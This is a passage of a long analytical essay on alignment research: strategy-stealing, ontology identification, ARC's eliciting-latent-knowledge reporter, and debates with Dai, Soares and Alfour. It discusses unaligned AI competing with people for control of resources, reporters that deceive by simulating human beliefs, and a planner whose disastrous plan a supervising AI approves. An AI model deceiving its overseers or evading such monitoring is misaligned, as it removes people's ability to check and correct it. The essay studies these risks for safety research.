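ARC equates its first two assumptions with an idea Christiano had named two years earlier. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) begins with a world in which unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of resources and people control the other 99. He would like people to decide what eventually happens to at least 99 per cent of the universe's resources. Jessica Taylor had given a symmetry argument for this outcome. If people are divided into 99 groups, each as large and as effective as the AI, each group can expect to end up with the same share as the AI, which gives people 99 per cent in total.

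This depends on the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if people can decide later what to use it for. The name comes from game theory, where a player "steals" a strategy by using one that the opponent could have used. An aligned AI therefore does not have to watch its rival and copy it.

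Making money is the easiest tactic to copy, because an aligned AI can run the same business as an unaligned one and pay the profits into a different account. Alliances are harder to copy. A group that works only with those who share its values benefits when there are many such people, so a majority can copy the tactic from a minority but not the reverse. Some tactics may be impossible to copy, such as a manoeuvre under obscure parliamentary rules that happen to favour one set of values.

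Christiano describes eleven ways in which the assumption could fail:

| Possible failure | How some values gain an advantage | Christiano's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment | People can build smart AIs but cannot make them pursue human goals | The most important failure |
| Drift between generations | Later people replace the values of earlier ones | About a tenth as worrying as other kinds of drift |
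| Other alignment problems | Institutions with some kinds of goals are easier to make effective | Real, but less worrying than AI alignment |
| Human fragility | An AI that needs no living people can threaten a plague | Storing people for later revival would work, but is almost certainly unnecessary |
| Persuasion as fragility | A rival changes what people want instead of killing them | Isolation would protect people, but they may refuse it |
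| Asymmetric persuasion | Some values are easier to argue for than others | Probably more important than fragility |
| Bargaining | A 1 per cent minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half | Could be serious; no strong view |
| Recklessness | Agents who don't mind extinction can use dangerous methods | Probably not serious |
| Coordination | AIs with simple, explicit goals can join forces more easily | Probably not serious |
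| Simulations | Some of a civilisation's influence may run through simulated worlds | Strange, but no obvious failure |
| Other preferences | People spend resources on the present while an AI saves everything | Mostly a one-time advantage |

Narrow elicitation could help with the first failure but would leave many of the others in place. The delegation scheme is especially exposed to the two failures that concern fragility, because it relies on living people who are still working out their values. Unlike an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, which can store that goal in a file, an AI whose goal is whatever its owner will eventually decide has to keep the owner alive, sane and free from manipulation, and a rival can undermine any of these.

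The last row shows how a large majority could shrink. If people put only a tenth of their resources into the long-term future and the AI puts in everything, the 99-to-1 split becomes 9.9 to 1, and the AI's share of influence rises from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent. Christiano thinks a majority could recover some of this, for example by taxing savings. It could also stop a dangerous minority instead of trying to outcompete it.

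Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't strictly true but is close enough that people can basically act as if it were. In a poll attached to the post, 23 named readers estimated the probability that the assumption is a good enough approximation to act on. Their answers ranged from 5 to 75 per cent, with a median of 28. They chose to take part and may have understood "good enough" differently, so the poll mainly shows that Christiano's judgment was not widely shared among them.

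Lukas Finnveden pointed out that Taylor's argument requires a contest in which one side's gain is always another's loss. A threat to destroy everything breaks that condition because everyone could lose. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, agreed that people who had solved alignment, held 99 per cent of resources and did not fight among themselves would probably keep their share, but he was less sure how they would get into that position. Under the assumption, people can keep the influence they start with, but if unaligned AIs already control most resources, copying their strategies will not win those resources back.

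### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai, who had written about these problems for years on the forum LessWrong, pressed Christiano hardest. He first separated two claims that people tend to merge under the one name. One is that people can acquire as much flexible influence as an unaligned AI, and the other is that this influence would lead to a good outcome. These correspond respectively to the fourth and third premises of the sufficiency argument, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Dai also doubted that people could always wait, because they may have to make some highly consequential decisions before the competition for resources is over.

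Dai's main objection was that an AI cannot both defer to people and compete at full strength. Christiano wanted AIs to be corrigible, meaning roughly that they keep people informed and in control and let people correct them. But people make mistakes that an ideal strategist would not. They may fail to see the value of a strategic location, a good reputation or a technology that takes decades to develop. An AI that defers to these mistakes falls behind a rival that doesn't make them. Dai compared this to a chess game against a superhuman opponent, where a player may know that the opponent is getting better positions but be unable to stop it except by handing every move to an AI that plays to win.

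Christiano answered that he had in mind much broader instructions than Dai supposed, something like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want" rather than "start a car company". He argued that if the user would agree that other agents are collecting more useful resources, an AI that understands the user should collect those resources too. Even an AI that understood nothing about its user should do at least as well as a strategy that serves many different long-term goals.

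Dai found this hard to reconcile with Christiano's earlier writing, which described AIs that stick to a user's short-term preferences. He suspected that "short-term" had a narrow meaning in discussions of safety and a much broader one in discussions of competition. Christiano said he meant the preferences about near-future events that people would hold on reflection, including a preference for staying in control. He acknowledged that his use of "narrow" in one older post had added to the confusion. He said he had little time to continue, and the two did not reach agreement.

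The delegation scheme, which ARC published two years later, gives a fuller answer to the chess example. The AI chooses its own moves. If it expects later delegates to value a strange position, it may take that position even when its owner sees no point in it. The owner can still reject any move that would leave them hungry or locked up the next day.

Under this answer, the owner can check tomorrow's meals but has to trust the AI's forecast of what the final delegate will want. As more of the AI's strategy depends on that forecast, the answers to the clear questions determine less of what it does. The scheme can therefore compete only if the AI's long-range forecasts are sound as well as honestly reported, and narrow elicitation secures only the honest reporting.

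### Ten years of daily handovers

A chain of delegates can also fail because of the people in it. Each one has to choose a good successor, and small errors may accumulate until the final delegate wants something that the first would have found appalling. If each handover has an independent probability p of going wrong, and a chain that goes wrong never recovers, the chance that it is still on course after n handovers is (1 − p)ⁿ. With one handover a day, ten years takes 3,650 steps:

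| Chance of going wrong at each handover | On course after 1 year | After 10 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 99.6% | 96.4% | 83.3% |
| 0.01% | 96.4% | 69.4% | 16.1% |
| 0.1% | 69.4% | 2.6% | Almost none |

Even if a person chose well on 999 days out of 1,000, only about 3 per cent of chains would stay on course for ten years. For 90 per cent to do so, the daily error rate would have to be below about 1 in 35,000. Nobody has measured the real rate, so these figures show how sensitive the scheme is to small errors but do not predict how often it would fail.

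ARC accepts that the process may go wrong, but calls the risk reasonable and essentially unavoidable. People already make choices every day that affect who they will be tomorrow, and anyone who hopes to reach good conclusions in old age depends on thousands of these choices. The AI only helps to bring about the tomorrow that people choose, and they can still change as slowly and cautiously as before.

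This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the scheme introduces a new danger, because people would depend on their future selves even if they refused to use the AI. It is also a reason to think the table may be too pessimistic, since real people do recover from mistakes. Suppose a chain that is on course has a 0.1 per cent chance each day of going off course, and a chain that is off course has a 1 per cent chance each day of returning. The proportion on course then settles at 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.001), or about 91 per cent, however long the chain becomes. The result depends heavily on whether people notice their errors and can still undo them.

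A broken chain also need not lead to a bad action today. Delegates who disagree about almost everything may still want their AI to have kept people alive and saved resources for them. The delegates' errors become more dangerous later, when people start spending those resources on what they have decided they want.

The comparison with ordinary life is also weaker because the delegation scheme lets a person choose tomorrow's self from a huge range of possible people, which nobody normally does. Someone who picks the candidate who seems best out of millions may select one whose faults are unusually hard to see. ARC notices a version of this problem and suggests that a person might sometimes prefer a distribution over delegates to a single favourite.

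Ordinary life also involves competition, and some kinds of bad thinking make people more likely to lose. In *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, Christiano imagines aligned AIs that compete on people's behalf, so that people can think about what they want without being disturbed by who is winning. He found this appealing but also frightening, because a community with badly flawed ways of reasoning, which would normally lose ground to others, could keep its share of resources indefinitely and spend it on projects that nobody really likes.

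Dai went further in the discussion of the post, arguing that the best human habits of reasoning had spread largely through conquest, or because societies adopted them to avoid being conquered or to match their rivals' living standards. Without that pressure, habits of thought might drift at random, as fashions in clothing do. He guessed that bad deliberation would destroy well over half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that 10 per cent would be lost to failures that the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10 per cent to harder ones. He saw little evidence for permanent decline on the scale Dai feared, and Dai replied that nobody could have direct evidence about the far future.

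Christiano and Dai disagree largely about whether people would recover from bad ideas. Christiano expects most people to abandon such ideas eventually, and Dai asked what would cause them to. Even on Christiano's lower estimate, ARC's reply shows that the scheme carries a risk people already face, but not that the risk is small enough for the third premise to hold.

In that discussion, Christiano was most concerned that people might use AI to lock in a mistaken view. This would reduce the chance of recovery to zero, and the figures in the table would apply from then on. He was inclined to restrict some kinds of binding commitment that AI might make possible, though he called such restrictions paternalistic. A narrow reporter could help enforce them, because the question of whether a plan would prevent people from reversing a decision is often unambiguous.

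## The view that unclear cases cannot be set aside

The sufficiency argument holds only if the world stays in states where the questions that matter have clear answers. ARC expects this to be true whenever the world is going well, and treats an unclear answer as a sign that something has already gone wrong.

In an older line of work, unclear cases are the central problem. On this view, a powerful AI will probably revise its picture of the world, and change the world itself, until ordinary concepts no longer fit. It probably cannot pursue a human goal safely unless it can extend the goal's concepts to the new circumstances.

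### Translating a goal into a new world model

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considered an agent whose goal refers to things in its own world model. If the agent adopts a better model, the goal may no longer refer to anything, and the agent can't plan until it has a new version of the goal. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis. His example is an agent that knows only classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it works out from the movement of atoms. A quantum model may not contain atoms as well-defined objects, so the agent no longer knows what to keep steady.

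The agent could avoid the crisis if its goal referred only to its own sensor readings, which mean the same under any model. De Blanc rejected this because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the outside world, and the agent might manipulate the readings.

He proposed translating the goal instead. The function U scores every state in the old model, O₀. The agent looks for a map φ from the states of the new model, O₁, to the states of O₀, and scores a new state s as U(φ(s)). The best map is the one under which each model, translated into the other, comes closest to predicting the same movements and observations.

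De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four places, can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that there are five places. The best of ten computer searches found this map:

| Place in the new corridor | Matching place in the old corridor |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
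| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The agent goes to place 5, as most people would expect. But suppose its goal had been to stand in place 3 of the old corridor, which was both third from the left and next to the right end. In the new corridor, place 3 is third from the left and place 4 is next to the right end. The map gives place 4 a score of 1 and place 3 a score of about 0.5, so the agent goes to place 4. If its owner had meant "third from the left", the agent is in the wrong place, and neither model contains the information needed to correct the mistake.

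ARC's objection to the method concerns clear cases. If someone tampers with the sensors, the map that best matches the two models makes the human simulator's mistake by mapping the real state to the one it resembles. De Blanc called his method ad hoc and too slow for large models, and suggested studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

### Carbon-14 and chimpanzees

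Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute where de Blanc worked, chose a goal that seems unambiguous. In Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an AI has to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, defined as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms.

Suppose programmers who know about atoms but not nuclei build an AI to make diamonds, and it can only consider universes made of indivisible atoms. The AI then sees experimental evidence of nuclear and quantum physics. A sensible agent would decide that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons, plus its electrons, and go on making diamonds. This AI can't consider that explanation, so the simplest one available to it is that an enormous computer made of indivisible atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding it the results. It would then try to make diamonds in the universe outside the computer,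 and ignore the real ones.

A commenter on the article replied that nobody would define a real AI's goals by hand this way. An AI that has learned what a word refers to under one theory of physics can use the same kind of learning under the next. This is a good answer to the story of the atomic AI, and it fits modern systems, which learn their concepts from data. But it doesn't address Yudkowsky's other point, that redrawing a category can settle a question of value.

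An AI that learns about neutrons finds that carbon-14 atoms have two more of them than ordinary carbon atoms. They are heavier but form the same bonds. Whether a crystal of carbon-14 counts as diamond depends on why people wanted diamonds. Yudkowsky compares this with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. Someone who thinks of a person as an indivisible whole may never have needed to answer it. A scientist who describes minds in terms of brain regions and abilities can state the facts about chimpanzees exactly: they have a smaller frontal cortex than people, they can plan and feel empathy, and they lack recursive language. Any definition of "person" in those terms will include chimpanzees or leave them out, so whoever writes it is also deciding how much chimpanzees matter.

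Yudkowsky suggests separating the formal part of the problem, such as how to find carbon if there were only one kind, from the edge cases. ARC divides the work in a similar way. For the edge cases, he would have the AI ask its programmers rather than act on a weighted mixture of the possible meanings. This helps if the programmers already have a view that the AI doesn't know about. If they have no view, they will have to make one up, and the AI will treat it as what they wanted all along. The AI also has to notice that it has reached an edge case before it can ask.

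### When features that went together come apart

Stuart Armstrong, who worked on AI safety at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, calls the general problem model splintering. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (Filan, 2022), he said it happens when the features or concepts behind a goal break down. Concept extrapolation is the task of extending those features or concepts past the point where they break down.

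In his simplest example, an AI gets a reward for pictures labelled "happy". In training, every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every other face has "sad", so the AI has no reason to distinguish the expression from the text. Later it learns to change the text and can write "happy" on a picture of someone who isn't smiling. The training data does not settle whether that deserves a reward. Armstrong's group published a test in which an AI has to notice when features that matched in training no longer match, and produce several possible meanings of its reward.

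Some concepts have one obvious successor. A car painted a new colour is still a car, and physicists carried the concept of energy over from Newton's theory to relativity. Other concepts have several successors, as when the everyday idea of temperature led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how people feel heat and cold, which can disagree. Armstrong places all these cases on a continuum, so splintering doesn't require a revolution in physics. Yudkowsky likewise expects an AI to run into trouble well before such a revolution, when it finds a more efficient way to represent things it already knows about.

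People can't easily list in advance the ways that features might separate. Armstrong describes pictures that show either one zero above another or one 1 above another. A person sees two features, the upper digit and the lower one, but every curve and stroke is also a feature that could sort the pictures. Only further examples, such as a zero above a 1, show which features can separate.

Armstrong considers this the centre of the alignment problem. People want an AI to bring about a safe and flourishing world, but they have no rigorous definition of "safe" or "flourishing" that covers every future it could create. As the AI becomes more capable, its world model changes and it can create more unusual futures. If its goals stay tied to the old features, they will fit those futures less and less well. On this view, unclear cases are a normal result of progress, and a good future will be full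 of them.

Armstrong doesn't think the task is hopeless. The men who declared that "all men are created equal" did not intend to give women the vote, yet he sees a fairly direct connection between their words and the suffragettes. He acknowledges that such extensions can fail, and knows of no theory showing that they must succeed or that they must fail.

ARC sets model splintering aside. That is reasonable if the AI can keep the world in states where it never has to extend a concept, and people can extend concepts themselves when they are ready. Armstrong's argument is a reason to doubt that the AI can keep the world in such states.

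### Three ways to understand the proviso

ARC's proviso could be any of three things:

- a prediction that, in good futures, the questions that matter will stay clear
- a rule that the AI must avoid plans that would make them unclear
- a default under which an unclear answer counts as "no"

These place very different demands on an AI. Suppose a disease is killing a woman's neurons, and she chooses a treatment that replaces each failing neuron with a device that sends the same signals. Afterwards she feels well and remembers her life. Someone asks the AI, "Is she alive and herself?"

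If devices have replaced 1 per cent of her neurons, she is still the same person. That is more than 800 million cells, but people already live with electrodes in their brains and nobody doubts who they are. At 30 per cent, some people would still say she is the same person, and others would say that she is partly someone else or that the question has no answer. At 100 per cent, some would say that she has survived in a new form, and others that she died and left behind a very good copy.

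This case mixes two kinds of doubt. There may be a right answer, which no human knows, about whether the devices support any conscious experience. If the AI knew it, an honest reporter would have to give it. But the question of whether the result is the same woman may have no right answer, as with the rebuilt chair.

| Neurons replaced | As a prediction | As a rule | As a default |
|---|---|---|---|
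| 1% | Correct: the question is still clear | The AI may offer the treatment | Counts as "yes" |
| 30% | Wrong, if the world is otherwise going well | The AI may not offer it | Counts as "no", though she feels well |
| 100% | Wrong, if the world is otherwise going well | The AI may not offer it | Counts as "no", just as if she had died |

### The prediction and the ventilator

The prediction requires the least of an AI because, if good futures keep the important questions clear, a reporter that answers clear questions honestly will be enough, and nobody has to build a way to detect unclear ones. The prediction is wrong if something that improves people's lives also makes a vital question unclear. The neuron treatment is a hypothetical example of this, but the mechanical ventilator has already done it in hospitals.

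Before ventilators, a person whose brain had stopped working soon stopped breathing, and the heart stopped within minutes, so doctors did not need to decide which of these events was death. Ventilators spread through hospitals in the 1950s and saved many patients who would have suffocated. They also kept some patients' hearts beating after their brains had been destroyed. In Armstrong's terms, the concept of death had splintered, because features that had always occurred together no longer did.

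In 1968 a Harvard Medical School committee led by the anaesthetist Henry Beecher proposed in *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* that doctors could declare a patient dead if the patient did not respond even to severe pain, had no reflexes, and made no attempt to breathe during three minutes off the ventilator. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity would help to confirm the diagnosis. Doctors had to repeat the tests at least 24 hours later and rule out extreme cold and sedative drugs, which can produce the same signs. In 1981 a model law for the American states defined death as a permanent end either to circulation and breathing or to all functions of the entire brain.

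This is strong evidence against the prediction in its plain form. Medicine was improving and nobody was manipulating anyone, yet people did not agree on whether certain patients in some of the world's best hospitals were alive. ARC would have been mistaken to conclude from this disagreement that something had already gone wrong.

The weaker prediction that the questions stay clear for nearly everyone still stands. In 1968 only a small number of patients were neither clearly alive nor clearly dead. An AI that kept the rest of the population alive and well would have done most of what people wanted, and it could have reported this honestly. But relying on the weaker prediction leaves the people whose cases are unclear unprotected. ARC doesn't count either answer about them as a failure, so a reporter could call all of them alive, or all of them dead, and still meet the narrow target.

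The tests set by Beecher's committee would not settle the neuron case either. The woman responds, moves and breathes at every stage, so she would pass as living even at 100 per cent. The committee had to decide about patients with a working heart and no working brain, so it had no reason to ask whether a brain could work without neurons.

### What an AI would need to obey the rule

If the proviso is treated as a rule for the AI to follow, it does not depend on good futures already being clear, because the AI keeps them clear by rejecting any plan that would put the woman, or anyone else, into a doubtful state. To obey the rule, the AI has to predict which plans would do this, and narrow elicitation does not provide that ability. The question "Would this plan make it unclear whether she is still herself?" also has borderline cases. People who agree that 1 per cent is clear and 30 per cent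 is not may be unable to say whether 8 per cent is clear.

*Implications of automated ontology identification*, a response to ARC's report, argues that an AI would need to understand human values to know where to stop. It considers a "conservative" reporter, which never answers yes when the truth is no, though it may wrongly answer no. Such a reporter would seem to be just what a cautious owner needs. It is also "helpful" if it correctly answers yes in at least one case that people could not label themselves. The argument then goes as follows:

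1. People label a set of easy cases, E₀. Training on them produces a conservative reporter that answers yes in at least one case outside E₀.
2. A conservative reporter's yes is always right, so people can add the new case to their labelled data. This gives a larger set, E₁.
3. Training on E₁ produces another conservative and helpful reporter, which adds at least one more case, and so on.
4. If every round succeeds, the process can stop only when the labelled set covers every case, however strange.

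The final set of reporters would extend human concepts correctly to situations nobody has imagined. That seems to require knowledge of what people care about, but people supplied only factual labels, such as whether a diamond was in a vault. Stopping before the strange cases seems to require the same knowledge, because the reporters must detect where those cases begin.

In an example from the discussion of the post, an AI operates on a pet dog and turns its whole body into a mirror image. Every organ works, but the dog's molecules are now reversed, so it can't live on any food on Earth and starves. An AI could turn a diamond into its mirror image without upsetting anyone, and could move or rotate the dog without harming it. To know that mirroring matters for the dog, the AI has to know what people want from a dog. The neuron treatment raises the same difficulty. Replacing a hip with a device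 leaves no doubt about who the patient is, and an AI that knew only that devices can replace body parts would have no reason to expect brains to be different.

Commenters proposed several ways to avoid this conclusion. One pointed out that the argument begins with questions that have objective answers but later includes cases where the meaning of the question is in doubt. Without those cases, it is much less surprising that a reporter could cover the rest. Another suggested that some new cases follow so directly from the labelled ones that a reporter could safely include those and no others. A third argued that a planner can choose a plan under which the diamond is clearly safe and leave the doubtful cases marked "ambiguous", so it doesn't need a verdict on every arrangement of molecules.

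These replies block the conclusion that no reporter could respect the boundary, and the post says it has no formal proof of impossibility. The dog is also an easier case than it looks, because its owner can ask whether it will be alive in a month, and the honest answer is no. But the woman with a partly artificial brain may never suffer any harm that a clear question would reveal. In her case, the planner needs a reporter that reliably marks doubtful cases as ambiguous, which ARC's target does not require.

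Researchers also study the more general problem of detecting unfamiliar situations. Plaut, at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that such situations are inevitable and that nobody can write or train a reward function in advance that will be right in all of them. He proposes that an AI detect its own uncertainty and then act cautiously, for example by asking for help. He notes that researchers have studied detection widely in tasks such as image classification, but less in systems that act in the world, where the dangers are greatest. A situation can also be unfamiliar without being unclear. The first patient with a single artificial neuron would be very unusual, but she would clearly still be the same person.

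Even an AI that could obey the rule perfectly would have to forbid any new life-saving invention that, like the ventilator, made the answer to a vital question unclear. The rule is also vulnerable to gradual change, because a plan that replaced a tiny fraction of the woman's neurons each year might never include a step that turned a clear answer into an unclear one.

The rule covers only what the AI does. If human doctors invent the treatment and patients want it, the question will become unclear even if the AI refuses to help. To keep it clear, the AI would have to stop the doctors, and few people would accept that from a machine meant to leave such decisions to humans.

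### Counting unclear answers as "no"

A default is more flexible than a rule because it can lower a plan's score without forbidding the plan. Armstrong proposed one in *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations*. He imagines a race of beings created to enjoy slavery. Once they exist, there is little point in freeing them against their will, and it is hard to say whether anyone should change what they want. But people can avoid the dilemma by never creating them and using robots without consciousness instead. Armstrong would therefore automatically penalize situations in which the ideas normally associated with a strong preference, such as the preference against slavery, no longer apply.

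Like ARC, Armstrong would rather avoid such situations than work out the right answer inside them. But his penalty applies only "initially at least", and other considerations can outweigh it. He gives changing ideas about sexuality as an example of a concept whose parts separated in a way people can accept on reflection. He admits that the penalty favours the status quo and may override what a person wants to some extent, but defends it as prudent. A commenter justified it differently, arguing that an AI that carries out the highest-scoring plan will act on its worst overestimates, whereas an underestimate only makes it miss an opportunity.

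The size of the penalty matters. Suppose that without treatment the woman has a 20 per cent chance of recovering and will otherwise die. The treatment is certain to leave her feeling well, but with 30 per cent of her neurons replaced. Let a clear yes score 1, a clear no score 0, and an unclear case score u.

- No treatment: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2
- Treatment: u

If an unclear answer counts as "no", u is 0 and the AI recommends leaving her to a probable death. If she had no chance of recovery, both options would score 0 and the AI would be indifferent between treating her and letting her die. If the penalty is mild enough that u is above 0.2, the AI recommends treatment. Someone has to choose u, and so decide how much a doubtful survival is worth. The reporter can't supply the number, because narrow elicitation excludes value judgments.

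The strict default does better with the ventilator. Suppose that, out of 100 patients who can't breathe, 60 recover on the ventilator, 30 die, and 10 end up in a state that nobody can classify. Without it, all 100 die. Even if the 10 count as dead, the ventilator saves 60 people. The rule would have rejected it because of those 10 patients.

Counting unclear answers as "no" also makes the result depend on how the question is worded. If a patient's state is unclear, doctors who ask "is he alive?" might stop treating him, while doctors who ask "is he dead?" might keep the ventilator running forever. The default therefore makes sense for choosing between plans, with questions worded so that "yes" is the good answer, but it is a poor guide to how to treat someone who is already in an unclear state. Armstrong made a similar distinction when a commenter pressed him about the willing slaves. He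 replied that people could prefer that such beings never exist and still not want to change them if they did. Likewise, a penalty on the neuron treatment gives no reason to treat a woman who has had it as less than a person.

The default has a more basic weakness when it relies on a narrow reporter, because it takes effect only if somebody realises that the answer is unclear. If asked whether the woman is alive and herself at 30 per cent, the reporter may simply answer yes, and ARC would not count that as dishonest.

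People can avoid this problem by asking a different question. "Have devices replaced any of her neurons?" has a clear answer at every stage, and so do "how many?" and "did she agree to it?" Someone who hears "30 per cent" can apply the default even if the reporter doesn't classify the case. If nobody has heard of the treatment, they can still ask why she behaves as she always did. As in the case of Bob and the capital of France, the ordinary explanation will be missing, and people can treat that as a warning. The same warning might appear at 1 per cent, where there is nothing to worry about, but a false alarm at that stage does much less harm than a missed warning at 30 per cent.

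The default can therefore work with a narrow reporter, as long as people ask about causes and set the penalty themselves. That makes it the most promising of the three readings of the proviso. People still have to decide what to do about the unclear cases they choose to allow.

### When people can afford to wait

ARC answers that people can put off deciding whether to replace their neurons until they have had much longer to think, and that if they never find a good answer, they can go on living without the treatment.

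The history of the ventilator shows how this can work. Doctors, lawyers and families had years to argue about the definition of death, and none of them were the patients whose status was in doubt. The decision was still imperfect. Beecher's committee openly gave the supply of organs for transplant as one of its reasons, so some critics suspected that the need for organs had shaped the definition. The law still varies, and New Jersey lets people refuse a diagnosis of brain death on religious grounds. But most doctors and courts had a workable standard, and they could revise it.

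Waiting works less well for someone who is dying. The woman with the brain disease can't put off her decision until philosophers agree about personal identity, and she will die if the AI keeps her in familiar conditions. ARC's delegation scheme partly helps her, because she could accept the treatment and leave later decisions to her sister.

A whole society has a harder problem if most of its members take the treatment before anyone has settled whether it preserves patients or replaces them with copies. The people deciding that question would then mostly be patients themselves. They would remember their old lives, feel like themselves, and say so in either case. To avoid this, the society would have to limit the treatment at first to those who would otherwise die, and settle the question while most people still had the brains they were born with.

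## The view that honest reporting would fail first

The dispute over unclear cases assumes that an AI answers honestly when a question is clear. Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in July 2022 that ELK, like most alignment research, offered no way to keep an AI honest once its abilities began to grow quickly. If he is right, it hardly matters whether honest answers would be enough for safety, because people won't have honest answers when they need them most.

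### An AI that outgrows its reporter

Soares expects an advanced AI to go through what he calls a sharp left turn. Its abilities begin to work far outside the situations it met in training, but whatever made it behave as its developers wanted doesn't carry over so well. He compares this with human evolution, where natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but people eventually became clever enough to invent birth control.

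He applied the idea to ELK in an imagined conversation with another alignment researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, and warned readers that he might be misrepresenting the people in his dialogues. In the plan he describes, developers train a reporter alongside the AI. When the reporter reports that the AI is starting to consider deceiving them, they train the AI further to remove the tendency.

Soares doubts that further training could do this, because the AI's new abilities might not come from training. Much of what people can do today comes from culture, which developed far faster than genes could change. An AI might likewise improve by building on its own discoveries, and developers could not then quickly correct it by adjusting the network.

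Soares also doubts that the reporter could keep reading the AI's concepts. A scientist who scanned the brains of mammals throughout their evolution might learn to read the visual cortex and tell what an animal was looking at. Her methods would work well until one primate invented language and abstract mathematics, but they would be little use for reading a thought about topology. He expects a reporter to fail in the same way, at about the time the AI becomes dangerous.

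If the reporter does keep up, it must be able to make sense of an alien mind. Soares thinks people will probably get that ability first from AIs that have already gone through the left turn. In that case, the developers would have a second very capable system whose honesty they couldn't guarantee.

Soares considers it harder to make such a system truthful than to make it fill the universe with diamond, because a diamond is a particular arrangement of carbon atoms, while truthfulness depends on what the listener understands, which translations of strange concepts count as manipulative, and what an honest speaker may leave out. This argument is weaker against narrow elicitation, which allows an AI to leave out a great deal and doesn't require it to explain new concepts. But a reporter must still be able to read the AI's concepts to answer even a narrow question such as "is the diamond still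 there?"

Soares thought one line of research did address the real problem. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, suspects that objective facts about the world determine which concepts are useful, so very different minds would develop many of the same ones. If so, people might learn to recognise those concepts in an AI no matter how much its thinking had changed. Soares thought the guess was probably wrong, but he welcomed the attempt.

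### Christiano asks for an example

Christiano replied in the discussion of the post that the objections were too vague to guide research. He agreed that an AI could gain abilities without its developers' training, and gave four ways it might happen:

- The AI searches internally for good explanations or plans.
- Some patterns of thought gain influence inside the AI and crowd out others, although nothing in the AI predicted that they would be useful.
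- The AI reasons about how to think better.
- The AI runs new algorithms that bring dangers of their own.

Christiano thought some of these were real problems but none was fatal. For instance, developers can't directly adjust a search inside the AI, so their training has to produce a search that is already aligned. For that to happen, training must reward the aligned search, and the aligned search must be about as easy to find as an unaligned one. He tentatively thought ARC's approaches would meet the first condition if they worked at all, and he saw no reason in principle why the second couldn't be met. If an aligned AI redesigned its own thinking, he hoped it would try to stay aligned and would treat a risky new method as a problem to solve.

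Christiano also rejected the idea that the reporter is an outsider decoding a finished mind, because ARC's reporter shares the predictor's computation and changes along with it. The scientist in Soares's example, by contrast, kept her old methods while the brains changed. Training adjusts a network in small steps, so developers who have a good reporter before a step only have to find a good one after it. Christiano asked why an AI's own thoughts would stay correlated with reality in strange circumstances when its reporter's answers did not. He had looked for kinds of thinking that would cause this difference, but none seemed decisive.

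Wentworth objected that the hard part may be stating the problem concretely, so researchers who work only on difficulties they can already state might never reach it. Christiano compared this to telling a cryptographer not to defend against a known attack because the real danger comes from unknown ones. He thought people learn about deep problems by working on examples, and he had no example of a method that overcame the known difficulties and then failed because of a sharp left turn.

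The complaint is fair, but existing methods failed for simpler reasons before a left turn could matter. ARC had no working reporter either, so Christiano couldn't show that one would survive a long series of small changes.

Christiano discussed a similar worry in December 2022 with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company. Alfour imagined a planner and a supervising AI that both handle one-day plans. The planner then learns to plan years ahead and proposes a disastrous plan, which the supervisor approves. Christiano asked what had enabled the planner to improve and why it had not improved the supervisor too. In Christiano's version, the two are parts of one network and learn from the same data, and if the planner uses a calculator, both see the result.

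The supervisor can always answer by reporting what the planner implicitly believes. Christiano argued that training would therefore lead to another way of answering only if it had a lower loss. This is a good reply to the claim that a reporter must fall behind the AI it reports on, but it does not show that the reporter will be honest. A reporter could keep pace with the AI and still act as a human simulator, telling people only what they would have concluded anyway, because doing so can have an even lower loss.

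Alfour also expected the way an AI stores information to change in the real world, so methods developed in the laboratory would stop working. Christiano replied that networks change how they represent things all the time. He argued that if such changes are common, researchers can study them in today's systems. If only one will happen, Alfour should be able to explain when and why.

The two came closer to agreement about thinking that happens outside the network. An AI that keeps notes and uses tools is part of a larger system, and the network may contain no information about what that system is doing for a reporter to read. Christiano accepted that even a network with pencil and paper could, in principle, disempower everyone without representing internally that it was doing so. He expected AIs to be better than people at solving this problem by the time it became serious. But people would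 first need to have made those AIs trustworthy.

### Honesty as an AI's best guess

Friedl and colleagues replace this kind of argument with definitions and proofs. They use causal influence diagrams, in which circles stand for events and conditions, squares for an agent's decisions, and diamonds for the reward it receives in training. An arrow means that one thing directly affects another or, if it points to a decision, that the agent can see the first thing when deciding.

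In their main example, an AI receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and someone asks it whether the sun was shining. Sunshine affects the measurements, so the diagram has arrows from sunshine to each of them. Neither the AI nor the developers can observe sunshine directly, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the AI's answer or to the reward. The AI may still be much better than the developers at working out from the measurements whether it was sunny.

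In this framework, an agent is a rule that gives a way of answering for every change in circumstances, such as a move to a hotter country or a jammed wind gauge. The agent is "robustly capable" if it earns the highest possible average reward under every such change. To solve ELK, developers must find a training strategy that produces an agent that is both robustly capable and honest.

One diagram, M\*, describes the world as it is, and another, Mᴬ, describes it as the AI represents it. For a question about some variable Y, the answer y is

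- truthful if Y = y
- honest if no other value of Y is more probable under Mᴬ, given what the AI observes

A football referee who relies on his linesmen can be honest and still say something false. If linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time wrongly report an offside and he repeats their call, he has made an honest mistake. Another referee wrongly believes that his linesmen have taken bribes, so he ignores their correct report and disallows a good goal. He is also being honest, because he announced what he believes.

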